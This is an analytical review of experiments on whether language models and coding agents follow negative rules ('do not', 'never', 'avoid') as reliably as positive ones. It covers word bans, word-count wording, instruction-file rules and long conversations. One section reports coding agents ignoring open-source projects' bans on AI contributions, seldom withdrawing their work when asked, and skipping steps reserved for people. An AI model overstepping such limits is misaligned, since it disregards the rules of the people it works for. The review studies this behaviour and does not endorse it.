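The closest comparison for the leading commercial models is Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026). Vasileva gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, short writing tasks with 1 to 12 rules and used a program to check whether they followed each rule. On average, the models obeyed a ban on one word 98 percent of the time when it was the only rule and 87 percent when there were at least eight rules.

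Vasileva did not run the tasks without the ban, and an essay on renewable energy might not have used the forbidden word anyway. Some of the recorded violations may also be false, because for three of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, the software often failed to separate the answer from the reasoning. A model that restated the ban while reasoning would then have been counted as breaking it.

This kind of error accounted for 50 of GPT-5.5's 58 failures on a related rule, which forbade a particular letter. In those cases, the model explained that the task was impossible, and the explanation contained the letter. Like the reply "I am not allowed to say Paris", these explanations are hardly evidence that the model ignored the rule.

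The same experiment also tested requirements. The models included a list of mandatory words 98 percent of the time when that was the only rule, but 80 percent of the time across prompts with any number of rules, compared with 90 percent for avoiding the forbidden word. Vasileva also gave the models contradictory pairs of rules. When one rule required numbers to be written as digits and another banned all digits, the models obeyed the ban in 84 to 91 percent of cases and the requirement in at most 4 percent. The two rules were not worded in parallel, and the ban had an advantage because a model can satisfy it by refusing to answer. Still, the results give no sign that prohibitions are harder in general for current models to follow than requirements.

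A frontier model known to overuse a word would make a better test, and OpenAI had one in April 2026. Staff noticed that GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins in Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI added an instruction against it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training that rewarded metaphors about creatures. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the instruction also forbids mentioning gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI doesn't report how often the model mentioned goblins before and after the change, but it published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so outsiders could have run the comparison.

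*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) provides some evidence of an effect in Claude, a commercial model, similar to what Ramnauth and Scassellati found in small open models. The researchers used a technique that identifies words a model's internal state makes it more likely to say later. When they told Claude not to think about something, the concept was less active than when they told it to think about it, but much more active than when nobody had mentioned it. Both results concern internal activity, not the wording of replies.

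### More likely or less likely?

The data in Rana's paper indicate that bans usually help, despite the subtitle "Why Negative Constraints Backfire". The base tendency averaged 0.80 among the 624 failures and 0.39 among the 1,876 successes, or about 49 percent over all prompts. Under the ban, the forbidden word appeared in about 23 percent of the answers. The ban therefore roughly halved the use of the word, even though the task often left no other correct answer. The comparison is approximate because the 49 percent is a calculated probability and the 23 percent is a count of sampled answers. A different mix of prompts would also change both figures. On the Taboo cards, bans cut the share of descriptions with a listed word by 71 percent for gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, 95 percent for Gemma and 98 percent for gpt-oss-20b with reasoning.

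The benefit depends almost entirely on how likely the word already was. In Rana's highest range of $P_0$, the ban lowered the word's probability by 56 percentage points on average. In the lowest range, large increases in the 62 failures offset small reductions in the 942 successes, leaving an average increase of less than one point. Banning a word that the model would hardly ever use therefore does not make it less likely on average, and occasionally leads the model to produce it.

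A developer could therefore check whether the model uses a word before banning it, and leave the word out of the prompt if it doesn't. If a ban is needed, Rana suggests not naming the word, for example by writing "Do not mention any cities" instead of banning "Paris", but did not test whether this works better.

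## One word-count rule worded as a demand and as a ban

A rule about length can be worded as a demand or as a ban, whereas a ban on a single word has no equivalent positive wording. The same answers satisfy "Answer using exactly eight words" and "Do not use more or fewer than eight words", and a program can check either rule by counting. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) used rules like these to test thirteen models from seven companies. They call the test WISE, for Wording Invariance and Sensitivity Evaluation.

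### Six wordings of one rule

The 100 tasks are short requests, such as naming the largest planet in the solar system, each with a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The researchers added the length rule in six wordings and collected three answers per task and wording from each model. A program split each whole answer at the spaces and counted the pieces, so headings and introductory phrases added to the total. An answer passed only if its count matched the target exactly.

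The two Gemini models gave answers averaging two to four words, whatever the target. Zhan and colleagues could not rule out a fault in how their software extracted the text and left both models out of the main results. The table covers the other eleven models, with 3,300 answers per wording. N is the target number.

| Label | Wording | Compliance rate | Average error, in words |
|---|---|---|---|
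| POS | Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% | 0.71 |
| NEG | Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% | 1.00 |
| NEVER | Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% | 0.91 |
| AVOID1 | Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% | 2.96 |
| AVOID2 | Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% | 0.83 |
| CNEG | Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% | 0.67 |

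Models broke the rule in half of their answers even when it was a plain demand, so counting was hard for them under either wording. They also had little opportunity to draft an answer and count its words, because GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning switched off and every output was limited to 120 tokens. Reasoning helped with the Taboo cards and might help here too.

NEG, NEVER and AVOID1 lowered compliance by more than chance would explain. AVOID2 and CNEG did not, although each contains two negatives and looks harder to understand. Negative wording alone therefore does not explain the lower compliance.

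The averages hide large differences between models. With AVOID1, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance fell from 54.7 to 4.7 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell only from 82.3 to 79.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 complied slightly more often with NEG than with POS.

Some of the failures look like misread negation. Asked for the largest planet in five words, Claude Haiku answered "Jupiter is the largest planet" under POS and "Jupiter is the largest planet here" under AVOID1. A model that overlooked "avoid" would be following an instruction to use any number of words other than five, which might explain the needless "here". GPT-4o mini, also supposed to use five words, replied "The capital of France is Paris", which has six and is how most people would answer if there were no length rule. Distinguishing misread negation from an ignored length rule would require knowing how often each model produces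 the required number of words without being told to, and WISE has no run without a length rule.

Priming is an unlikely explanation, because every wording names the permitted number and none names a forbidden one.

### A positive sentence that did almost as badly

Besides being negative, AVOID1 is longer than POS and puts the number at the end. To separate these differences, Zhan and colleagues wrote two additional positive wordings and tested them on nine of the models.

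| Wording | Compliance rate, nine models |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. (AVOID1) | 33.8% |

Putting the number last in a positive sentence caused a drop of 18.2 percentage points, nearly as large as the 21.1-point drop with AVOID1. Comparing only POS and AVOID1 would have made the ban seem responsible for the whole drop.

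That near-tie is due in large part to Claude Opus 4.8, which complied 83.0 percent of the time with AVOID1 but only 35.7 percent with the late-number sentence. The other eight models average 36.8 percent for the late number and 27.7 percent for AVOID1, a gap of about nine points, compared with three when Claude Opus 4.8 is included. Seven of the nine models complied less often with the ban than with the late-number sentence.

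Zhan and colleagues also tried four more avoidance and exclusion wordings on the original eleven models, and all of them scored below POS:

- "Your answer should have no length other than N words": 36.9 percent.
- "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words": 34.0 percent.
- "Avoid an answer with a word count different from N": 25.2 percent.
- "Use no word count except N" (EXCLUDE1): 18.7 percent. This wording often produced very short replies, such as "Jupiter" or "Au".

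The paper concludes that length, position, scope and negation all affect the scores. The scores also fit a simpler pattern, in which wordings with the phrase "exactly N words" do better. The four wordings that contain it scored between 46.9 and 54.9 percent, and the other eight scored between 18.7 and 40.8 percent. Two of the four are negative (AVOID2 and CNEG), and one of the eight is positive (the sentence with the late number). The study wasn't designed to test this, and the wordings differ in other ways, so the pattern may be a coincidence. But people who want an exact length often use that phrase, and models may have learned to respond to it.

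If so, the good scores for "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" are weak evidence that models can work out a double negative, because a model that skipped "Do not fail to" would comply just as well.

### Keywords, ranges and JSON

Six of the models also took three other tests, each worded as a positive instruction, as a direct ban and as an instruction to "avoid" something. The first required the answer to include a given keyword exactly once. The second required an answer of 8 to 12 words. The third required an answer in JSON, a data format that programs can read, with specified fields and no surrounding text.

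| Test | Positive | Direct ban | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| 8 to 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| JSON only | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

The keyword test produced the largest losses, and in most failures the model left the keyword out. In an analysis that added one Gemini model, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 23 percent under the positive wording to 59 percent under "avoid", while repeated use of the keyword became rarer. The models seem to have misread a ban on the wrong number of uses as a ban on the word itself. This is the opposite of ignoring "not", because the model refrains from more than the rule forbids. Compliance fell from 70 to 9 percent for GPT-4o mini but rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 88 to 91 percent.

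For the 8-to-12-word range, the loss under the direct ban was small enough to be due to chance, but the loss under "avoid" was not.

In the JSON test, the "avoid" wording did best only because of GPT-4o mini, whose success rate rose from 7 to 55 percent. The other five models averaged about 14 percent under both wordings. Both Claude models failed every time under all three wordings. Most failures in the test involved formatting marks around otherwise plausible JSON.

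### Human readers and model rankings

Models might comply less with a wording because it is ambiguous, which would be a fault in the instruction. Zhan and colleagues asked five people whether each of 24 instructions required exactly N words. These were POS, AVOID1 and the four other avoidance and exclusion wordings, each with four values of N. For every wording, at least 90 percent of the judgements were "yes". POS and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" each received twenty "yes" judgements out of twenty, yet the models complied with the second 12.2 points less often.

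The check did not include NEG, NEVER, AVOID2 or CNEG. It tested only whether people understood the rule, so it doesn't show whether they would write more answers of the wrong length under AVOID1. Nobody asked the models the same question as a separate test of their understanding.

The choice of wording also changes which model ranks first. Under POS, Claude Opus 4.8 came first of eleven. Under EXCLUDE1, it dropped to fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose to first, and DeepSeek V4 Pro moved from seventh to third. Of the pairs of models with a clear order under both wordings, 24 percent swapped places. For the other avoidance and exclusion wordings, the figure was between 7 and 19 percent. A benchmark that states each rule in only one way therefore partly measures how well a model handles that wording.

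### The excess fraction

Matched wordings make it possible to estimate how many violations the negative wording is responsible for. Let $v_{\text{neg}}$ be the violation rate under the negative wording and $v_{\text{pos}}$ the rate under the positive one. The *excess fraction* is

$$E = \frac{v_{\text{neg}} - v_{\text{pos}}}{v_{\text{neg}}}$$

The violation rate was 50.5 percent for POS and 61.0 percent for NEG. The difference of 10.5 points is about 17 percent of NEG's rate, a share called the excess fraction. For AVOID1, which had a violation rate of 71.1 percent, the excess fraction is about 29 percent. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate, for example, what share of lung cancers among smokers is due to smoking.

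The excess fraction is a minimum. To see why, imagine giving a model each task under both wordings, and sort the tasks by the result:

- $a$ is the share in which the model breaks the rule under both wordings.
- $b$ is the share in which it breaks the rule only under the negative wording.
- $c$ is the share in which it breaks the rule only under the positive wording.

Then $v_{\text{neg}} = a + b$ and $v_{\text{pos}} = a + c$. The quantity of interest is the share of violations under the negative wording that would not have occurred under the positive one, which is $b/(a+b)$. Substituting into the formula for $E$ gives

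$$\frac{b}{a+b} = E + \frac{c}{a+b}$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the true share is at least $E$. It equals $E$ only if $c$ is zero, meaning that every answer that would fail under the positive wording would also fail under the negative one.

The share also has a maximum. The model complies with the positive wording on every task in $b$, and under POS it complied 49.5 percent of the time. So for NEG the true share can be at most 49.5 divided by 61.0, or 81 percent. For AVOID1 the maximum is 70 percent. The compliance rates alone thus place the share between 17 and 81 percent for NEG, and between 29 and 70 percent for AVOID1, before allowing for sampling error.

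None of this shows whether the negative wording caused a particular violation. If a model told not to use more or fewer than eight words writes nine, the excess fraction does not show whether it would have written eight under the positive wording. Even a second run with the same wording might give a different count.

The result also depends on which positive sentence serves as the comparison. In the nine-model test, AVOID1 had a violation rate of 66.2 percent.

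| Positive wording compared with AVOID1 | Its violation rate | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 45.1% | 32% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 51.8% | 22% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 63.3% | 4% |

The 32 percent figure is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to rewrite AVOID1, because the developer can use the best positive sentence. Measuring how much of the trouble comes from negation requires a positive sentence that is as awkward as the ban in other respects, and the late-number sentence is the closest match.

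The 4 percent minimum is too low, however, because gains in some models cancel losses in others. Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek Chat did better with AVOID1 than with the late number. The same reasoning gives a minimum for each model separately, with these two counted as zero. The overall minimum then rises to about 14 percent, although counting negative results as zero lets chance raise it a little.

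The excess fraction also depends on how hard the rule is to follow. In the test with 8 to 12 words, "avoid" lowered compliance by only 8.8 points, but the excess fraction is 45 percent because so few answers failed under the positive wording. It is about 60 percent for the keyword test and −9 percent for JSON, where the negative wording did better overall. An excess fraction from one task is therefore a poor estimate for another, so a figure from counting words cannot be applied to an agent that deletes files.

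### The advice to say what to do

Developers are often advised to tell a model what to do instead of what not to do. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives that advice for controlling the format of replies. In place of "Do not use markdown in your response", it suggests "Your response should be composed of smoothly flowing prose paragraphs." An OpenAI help article has a similar rule, and Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends showing a model examples to follow rather than examples to avoid. All three illustrate the advice with a before-and-after pair, but none reports a measurement of its effect.

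The prompts in each pair also differ in more than phrasing. In OpenAI's example, the weaker prompt for a customer service agent forbids asking for a username or password. The better one still tells the agent to refrain from such questions, but also to diagnose the problem and refer the customer to a help page. Any improvement could come from the extra information. Google contrasts "Don't end haikus with a question" with "Always end haikus with an assertion", and follows each with a sample poem. The first poem ends in a question, so a model may copy what the prompt forbids.

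Anthropic and OpenAI often use bans in their own prompts. Anthropic's guide includes a sample prompt with "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points", and its improved version of "NEVER use ellipses" keeps the ban and adds the reason for it. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* tells developers to state both what the model should do and what it should never do. One of its sample instructions forbids Markdown formatting in almost the same words as an instruction that Anthropic advises against.

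OpenAI's guides to particular models do not settle on one approach:

- OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises keeping words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules without exceptions. That applies to strict demands as much as to bans.
- OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* offers a prompt against stock phrases that names the unwanted words, including "delve" and "leverage". The Taboo results suggest that this can work.
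- OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* has no general rule in favour of positive wording, and its sample prompts mix demands and bans.

A Google guide to Gemini 3, which also gives no data, warns that in complex requests the model may drop a ban that comes too early in the prompt, and recommends putting bans at the end. The same warning covers word counts and formatting rules, so the problem it describes is not limited to negation. The guide also advises against broad bans such as "do not infer", which can lead the model to stop doing basic arithmetic. This resembles the missing keywords in WISE, where models also avoided more than the instruction ruled out.

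WISE provides some of the missing evidence. It supports the advice to use positive wording for exact lengths and keywords, where the short positive sentence beat most of the negative ones. But another positive wording, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", did worse than "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words". Because all of its wordings carry the same information, the study also doesn't test what may be the main benefit of positive wording, which is that an instruction like "refer the customer to the help page" tells the model what to do in place of the forbidden act.

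Two of the companies' guides report measurements, but of shorter system prompts rather than positive wording. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that shorter system prompts raised scores on a sample of internal coding tests by roughly 10 to 15 percent. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company cut over 80 percent of the system prompt for Claude Code, its coding agent, without a measurable loss on its coding tests. The deleted text included bans on long comments in code, which Anthropic replaced with a positive instruction to "write code that reads like the surrounding code". Because so much else changed at the same time, the result does not isolate the effect of positive wording. The two instructions also differ in content, since Claude was previously supposed to write no comments by default and is now supposed to write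 about as many as the surrounding code has.

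## A commenting rule for coding agents

Coding agents usually get their standing rules from an *instruction file*, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent software loads at the start of every session. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording of one rule in such a file changes how often agents follow it. One model, Claude Sonnet 5, followed the rule far less often when the rule began with "Never". But the rule did not ban an action, so the result applies only loosely to bans such as "Do not delete files".

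### One rule in four styles

The rule required a marker comment, "# @tracked", in every Python function that the agent added or changed. The comment has no effect on the program, and an agent would almost never write it unprompted, so any compliance must come from the rule.

The prescriptive version was "Add the comment '# @tracked' on the line directly below the def line of every ..." The def line is the first line of a Python function. The prohibitive version was "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment '# @tracked'", with the same placement. An explanatory version gave the prescriptive instruction and explained that an audit system uses the comment to find functions an agent has touched. A conditional version began "If you add or modify a Python function".

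The researchers took 86 programming tasks from ten software projects that already had instruction files, and added one version of the rule as the last line of the file. Each of four combinations of model and agent software attempted every task three times with each version. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent added or changed carried the comment. The researchers excluded sessions in which the agent touched no Python function. The table gives the compliance rates in percent.

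| Model and agent software | Prescriptive | Explanatory | Conditional | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, qwen-code | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, qwen-code | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The gap between the prescriptive and prohibitive versions was statistically significant for Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b, but not for Claude Opus 5 or Qwen3-Coder-Next. Tsuchida and colleagues warn that their tests may overstate significance because tasks from the same project share code and an instruction file.

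### A low excess fraction with near-total failure

As with the word-count rule, the violation rates under the two wordings give a minimum (the excess fraction) and a maximum for the share of violations that the negative wording caused.

| Model | Violations, prescriptive | Violations, prohibitive | Minimum share due to wording | Maximum share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 29.3% | 25% | 100% |
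| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.4% | 82.7% | 66% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.3% | 99.6% | 6% | 7% |

The prohibition caused at least two thirds of Claude Sonnet 5's violations, before allowing for sampling error. The corresponding minimum for Claude Opus 5 is based on a difference that could be due to chance.

Gpt-oss-120b has the lowest excess fraction of the three models, but it broke the rule almost every time. In 1,000 sessions, it would fail about 996 times with the prohibitive wording and about 933 times with the prescriptive wording, so changing the wording could prevent only about 63 failures. Its excess fraction is low because it rarely followed the rule under either wording, not because it handled "never" well.

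The result here also depends on which positive sentence the prohibitive version is compared with. Gpt-oss-120b did better with the explanatory version, and using that as the baseline raises the excess fraction from 6 to 20 percent.

Tsuchida and colleagues ran the two open models only on qwen-code, so the cause of their frequent failures could be the models, the software or the combination. Near-total failure on a particular rule is not unusual. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 2,053 rules from real instruction files against changes agents had made in the same projects. Agents always followed 54 percent of the rules and never followed 37 percent. These figures are rough, because half the rules had three or fewer relevant changes and about three in ten of the automatic checks did not test the rule correctly. By contrast, *Precedent or Intent?*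 (2026) reports that agents followed a written rule in 59 of 60 runs, even though all the comparable existing code did the opposite. Without any guidance, they never made the required choice.

### A requirement with two negatives

The two negatives in "Never add or modify a function without the comment" cancel out, so the rule requires the same thing as the prescriptive sentence and the two wordings can be compared fairly. But an agent breaks this rule by omitting a comment, which makes it different from a ban on an action such as deleting files.

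Several explanations for why models break prohibitions therefore do not apply here. Naming "# @tracked" cannot prime a violation, because the rule requires that comment. The agent also has to remember to take an unlikely action rather than suppress a likely one.

The agents may still have misread the negation. An agent that overlooked "never" would read an instruction to modify functions without the comment, which is what it would do anyway. The result would look the same as ignoring the rule, and the researchers did not separately ask the models what the sentence required. There is no sign that agents misread the rule as a ban on changing functions at all, a mistake similar to models leaving out keywords in the word-count study. Across all four combinations, the researchers dropped a similar number of sessions because the agent changed no function: 74 under the prohibitive wording and 72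 under the prescriptive one.

The sentences also differ in ways unrelated to negation. Only the prescriptive and explanatory versions open with the command to add the comment, and only they contain the word "every". These two versions scored higher than the other two in all four combinations. The word "every" may matter because a session counted as a failure if even one function lacked the comment. Tsuchida and colleagues wrote only one text per style, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of such differences from the effect of negation.

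The conditional version is a closer match for the prohibitive one because it also mentions the function before the comment. With the conditional version as the baseline, the excess fraction for Claude Sonnet 5 falls from 66 to 22 percent. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the prohibitive version than with the conditional one, although that difference could be due to chance. Negation probably reduced Sonnet's compliance somewhat, but much of the 54-point gap may come from other differences in wording.

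### Bans on acts

Real instruction files contain many bans of the kind that this experiment left out. The file for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, which *ContextCov* (2026) reproduces in part, forbids compiling the program with a particular command. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that 8 percent of files with rules on writing tests prohibit trivial tests, and 5 percent prohibit weakening a test to make it pass. Agent makers also write bans, such as "Never create files unless they're absolutely necessary," which appears in the prompt of the agent OpenCode, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents.

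The broadest evidence on such rules comes from Harness-IF, in which Huang and colleagues scored 256 rules on 60 coding tasks with 12 models. They label each rule by its logical form, and note that forbidding and requiring the same content are different instructions. Their main breakdown nevertheless pools the two forms, with 76 percent compliance. A second breakdown comes closer to separating them:

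| Kind of rule | Judgements | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids an act or sets an upper limit | 8,443 | 20.8% |
| Demands an act or sets a lower limit | 27,306 | 23.8% |

Agents thus broke prohibitions slightly less often than requirements. The comparison does not show that "do not" is easier to follow, because the two groups of rules concern different things, and an agent may obey a ban because it would not have done the forbidden thing anyway. The three-point difference is also small given the uncertainty in the scoring. A language model helped reach 87 percent of the verdicts, and when the researchers substituted another judge, the two judges agreed on only 62 percent of 116 comparable cases. Still, if negation were a major source of violations in coding work, agents would probably have broken prohibitions clearly more often than requirements.

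All 12 models did worse on rules that opposed their usual behaviour than on the full set, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Models followed ordinary rules more than 99 percent of the time and rules against their defaults about nine percentage points less often. Most of the failures involved web page styling, including a requirement to use a particular styling method. Most of the others involved a ban on urllib, a standard Python library for fetching web pages. Models therefore broke both requirements and bans that opposed their defaults. Some models also stated a rule correctly in their plan and then broke it in the code, and misreading the word "not" is unlikely to explain those failures.

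Other measurements of coding rules group them by subject. In *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), the best of 19 configurations satisfied 70 percent of individual rules, and failures were concentrated in the order of work, tool use and reporting. These figures show that agents often break rules, but not whether negative wording is responsible.

### Projects that ban AI contributions

Some open-source projects refuse contributions produced by AI. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) gave four agents bugs to fix in such projects. To comply, an agent had to decline and cite the project's policy as the reason. The table shows how many runs complied.

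| What the agent received | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project files as they were | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| A reminder to follow the project's AI policy | 0 of 28 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The ban, quoted in the instruction file | 0 of 27 | 0 of 29 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| A request afterwards to withdraw the work | 4 of 27 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

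Negation is not needed to explain the first row, because the agents had rarely read the rule. The study also covered rules on disclosing AI use, running checks and leaving certain steps to a person. Across all of them, agents opened the file containing the rule in only 12 of the 347 runs where the software had not already loaded it.

In the third row, the software loaded the exact text of the ban, and agents still almost never declined. Quoting a different rule in the same place, a requirement to disclose AI use, raised compliance to between 60 and 77 percent for three of the four agents. This contrast alone can't rule out negation as the cause, because declining a task and adding a disclosure differ in far more than wording.

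The last row is more informative. After an agent had submitted a fix, the researchers named the rule it had broken and asked it to withdraw the work. "Withdraw" is a positive instruction, so an agent that had merely misread the ban should have been able to comply. Agents withdrew the work in 13 of 117 runs. Agents also failed to follow rules that reserved a step for a person. In 37 runs, no agent left that step to a person without help, although "ask a person to do this" contains no negation.

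Negation is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. It could still contribute. Withdrawing finished work may be harder than declining at the start, and Yang and colleagues did not test a positive instruction to decline before the work began. They suggest that agents readily extend their work but resist undoing it, perhaps because training never rewards them for stopping.

Part of the problem may be that the user's request for a bug fix conflicted with the project's ban. Following the user counts as another aim in the broad sense, even if the model has no goal of its own. The scoring was also strict, because the agents worked in an isolated copy of the project and the researchers treated a finished fix with a written description as a submission. An agent that prepared the fix and expected the user to decide whether to submit it would have counted as breaking the ban.

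### A study in which bans did better

The usual advice is to tell a model what to do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, recommend the reverse for coding agents. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, an instruction file with 18 rules and had it attempt 35 bug fixes that it had sometimes solved and sometimes failed in earlier runs. It solved 65.7 percent. They then removed one rule at a time. Seven removals changed the success rate by more than five percentage points:

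| Rule removed | Form | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code | Ban | −20.0 |
| Do not install new dependencies | Ban | −8.6 |
| Do not modify unrelated files | Ban | −5.7 |
| Preserve backward compatibility | Demand | +8.6 |
| Handle relevant edge cases | Demand | +11.4 |
| Read the existing tests | Demand | +14.3 |
| Follow the existing code style | Demand | +14.3 |

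(To refactor code is to reorganise it without changing what it does. Dependencies are outside software that a program needs.)

All three helpful rules were bans and all four harmful ones were demands, a split that would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Each task counts for 2.9 points, so the third ban's effect is a difference of only two tasks. Two other bans in the file made almost no difference. Only the refactoring rule had an individually significant effect, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules.

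Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They applied each rule alone to 17 tasks that the agent normally solved. The ban on new dependencies was among the three most damaging rules, with four failures, compared with the two that would have been normal without any rule. The full file of 18 rules did not clearly help either, since the agent solved between 68.6 and 74.3 percent of the same 35 tasks with no rules.

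More importantly, the study measured whether the agent fixed the bug, not whether it followed the instruction. Agents might follow demands more reliably than bans and still fix more bugs under bans. "Follow the existing code style" may lower the success rate because the agent obeys it and spends effort on style. "Do not refactor unrelated code" may help because it keeps the agent from changing code that already works.

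The file also contained a positive rule close in meaning to that ban, "Make minimal, targeted changes that directly address the issue." Removing it lowered performance by only 2.9 points. But the file contained both rules, so the ban could still have limited the agent's changes when the positive rule was removed. According to *Harness Engineering*, Claude Code's own prompt also warns against refactoring beyond the request, so the agent may have had a similar ban even after the researchers removed theirs. A direct test would give the agent one rule at a time and count unrelated changes as well as fixed bugs.

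## Bans and requirements in long conversations

An agent usually reads its rules at the start of a session and may still be working hours later. In April 2026, an independent researcher affiliated with the University of South Florida published an experiment on whether models keep following bans as reliably as requirements. In 4,416 trials with 12 models, some became steadily less likely to obey a ban on bullet points as the conversation grew, but kept including a required incident number.

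### Eight rules in a debugging session

Each model acted as an assistant to engineers who wanted to know why connections in a web application had timed out. On its second turn, it read a policy file with eight rules. Three required it to begin every reply with "STATUS:", end it with "[AUDIT-OK]", and include the incident number INC-08453. The other five banned bullet points, headings marked with "#", code blocks, words such as "I" and "my", and the word "however".

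The debugging followed a script up to turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25. The user then asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against each rule.

The researcher recorded results for each rule for only four models. The table gives compliance rates, in percent, for conversations without added text. Each figure comes from about 30 trials, so a rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 18 points.

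| Model | Rule | Turn 5 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | No bullet points | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| | Incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | No bullet points | 60 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| | Incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nemotron 120B | No bullet points | 77 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 50 | 63 |
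| | Incident number | 37 | 83 | 77 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | No bullet points | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The researcher's conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist doesn't fit the other rules well. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, from 100 to 53 percent, but its compliance with the remaining three bans stayed at 87 percent or higher. Qwen and Nemotron stayed at 90 percent or higher on every ban except the one on bullet points. Compliance with some requirements was also low. Qwen ended its summary with "[AUDIT-OK]" less than half the time at every depth, and at turn 5 Nemotron followed all three requirements less often than the ban on bullet points.

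Bullet points may have been the main problem because the models already tended to use them. Detailed technical summaries lend themselves to lists, which chatbots often write with bullet points, whereas a summary can easily avoid the word "however". The researcher rated the bullet-point ban and the incident-number rule as equally hard. But every condition included the rules, so it is unknown how often each model would have used bullet points without them.

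The wording of the rule also blurs the contrast between bans and requirements. The full rule, "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points," combines a requirement with a ban, so a summary with bullet points broke both. Naming the permitted alternative evidently did not stop the model from breaking the rule.

For the other eight models, the researcher reports only how often they broke at least one of the eight rules. Between turns 5 and 25, that rate rose from 3 to 47 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and fell from 10 to 3 percent for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o mini broke at least one rule in every trial. These figures don't show whether the broken rules were bans or requirements.

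All eight rules concern formatting. The researcher acknowledges that bans with practical consequences, such as a ban on revealing passwords, might weaken at a different rate.

### What the control conditions isolate

A second condition used the same conversations but added descriptions of twenty cloud-computing tools. The added text cut Qwen's compliance with the ban on bullet points at turn 5 from 60 to 10 percent. It lowered Mistral's compliance at turn 5 from 73 to 50 percent but had no consistent effect on later turns. Mistral's decline therefore did not depend on the added text.

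A third condition replaced the tool descriptions with neutral filler to separate the effect of their content from that of their length. The filler produced 38 percent of the descriptions' effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B, so content seems to have mattered more than length. Only these two models received the filler, and neither has results for individual rules, so this condition provides no evidence about bans in particular.

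By turn 25, the rules are further back in the input, and the input also contains many more of the model's own replies. Either change could explain the decline, and no condition tests them separately.

### Diluted attention or copied replies

The researcher favours the first explanation. To obey a ban, a model has to suppress a habit in every reply, but it pays less attention to the policy file as other text accumulates. Eventually the ban has too little influence to overcome the habit.

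The rival explanation is that models copy their own earlier replies. Each reply that includes the incident number gives the model an example to follow, while a reply without bullet points gives it nothing comparable to copy. But if the model breaks the ban and uses bullet points at turn 8, they are still in its input at turn 16. Copying could therefore keep the model following requirements and also make it repeat violations of bans.

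The researcher argues that copying can't be the whole explanation, because some requirements were unreliable at turn 5. But copying would need time to have an effect, and Nemotron's use of the incident number rose from 37 percent at turn 5 to 100 percent at turn 25. With diluted attention alone, the rate should have fallen. Qwen's use of "[AUDIT-OK]" did not rise, however, so copying doesn't explain everything.

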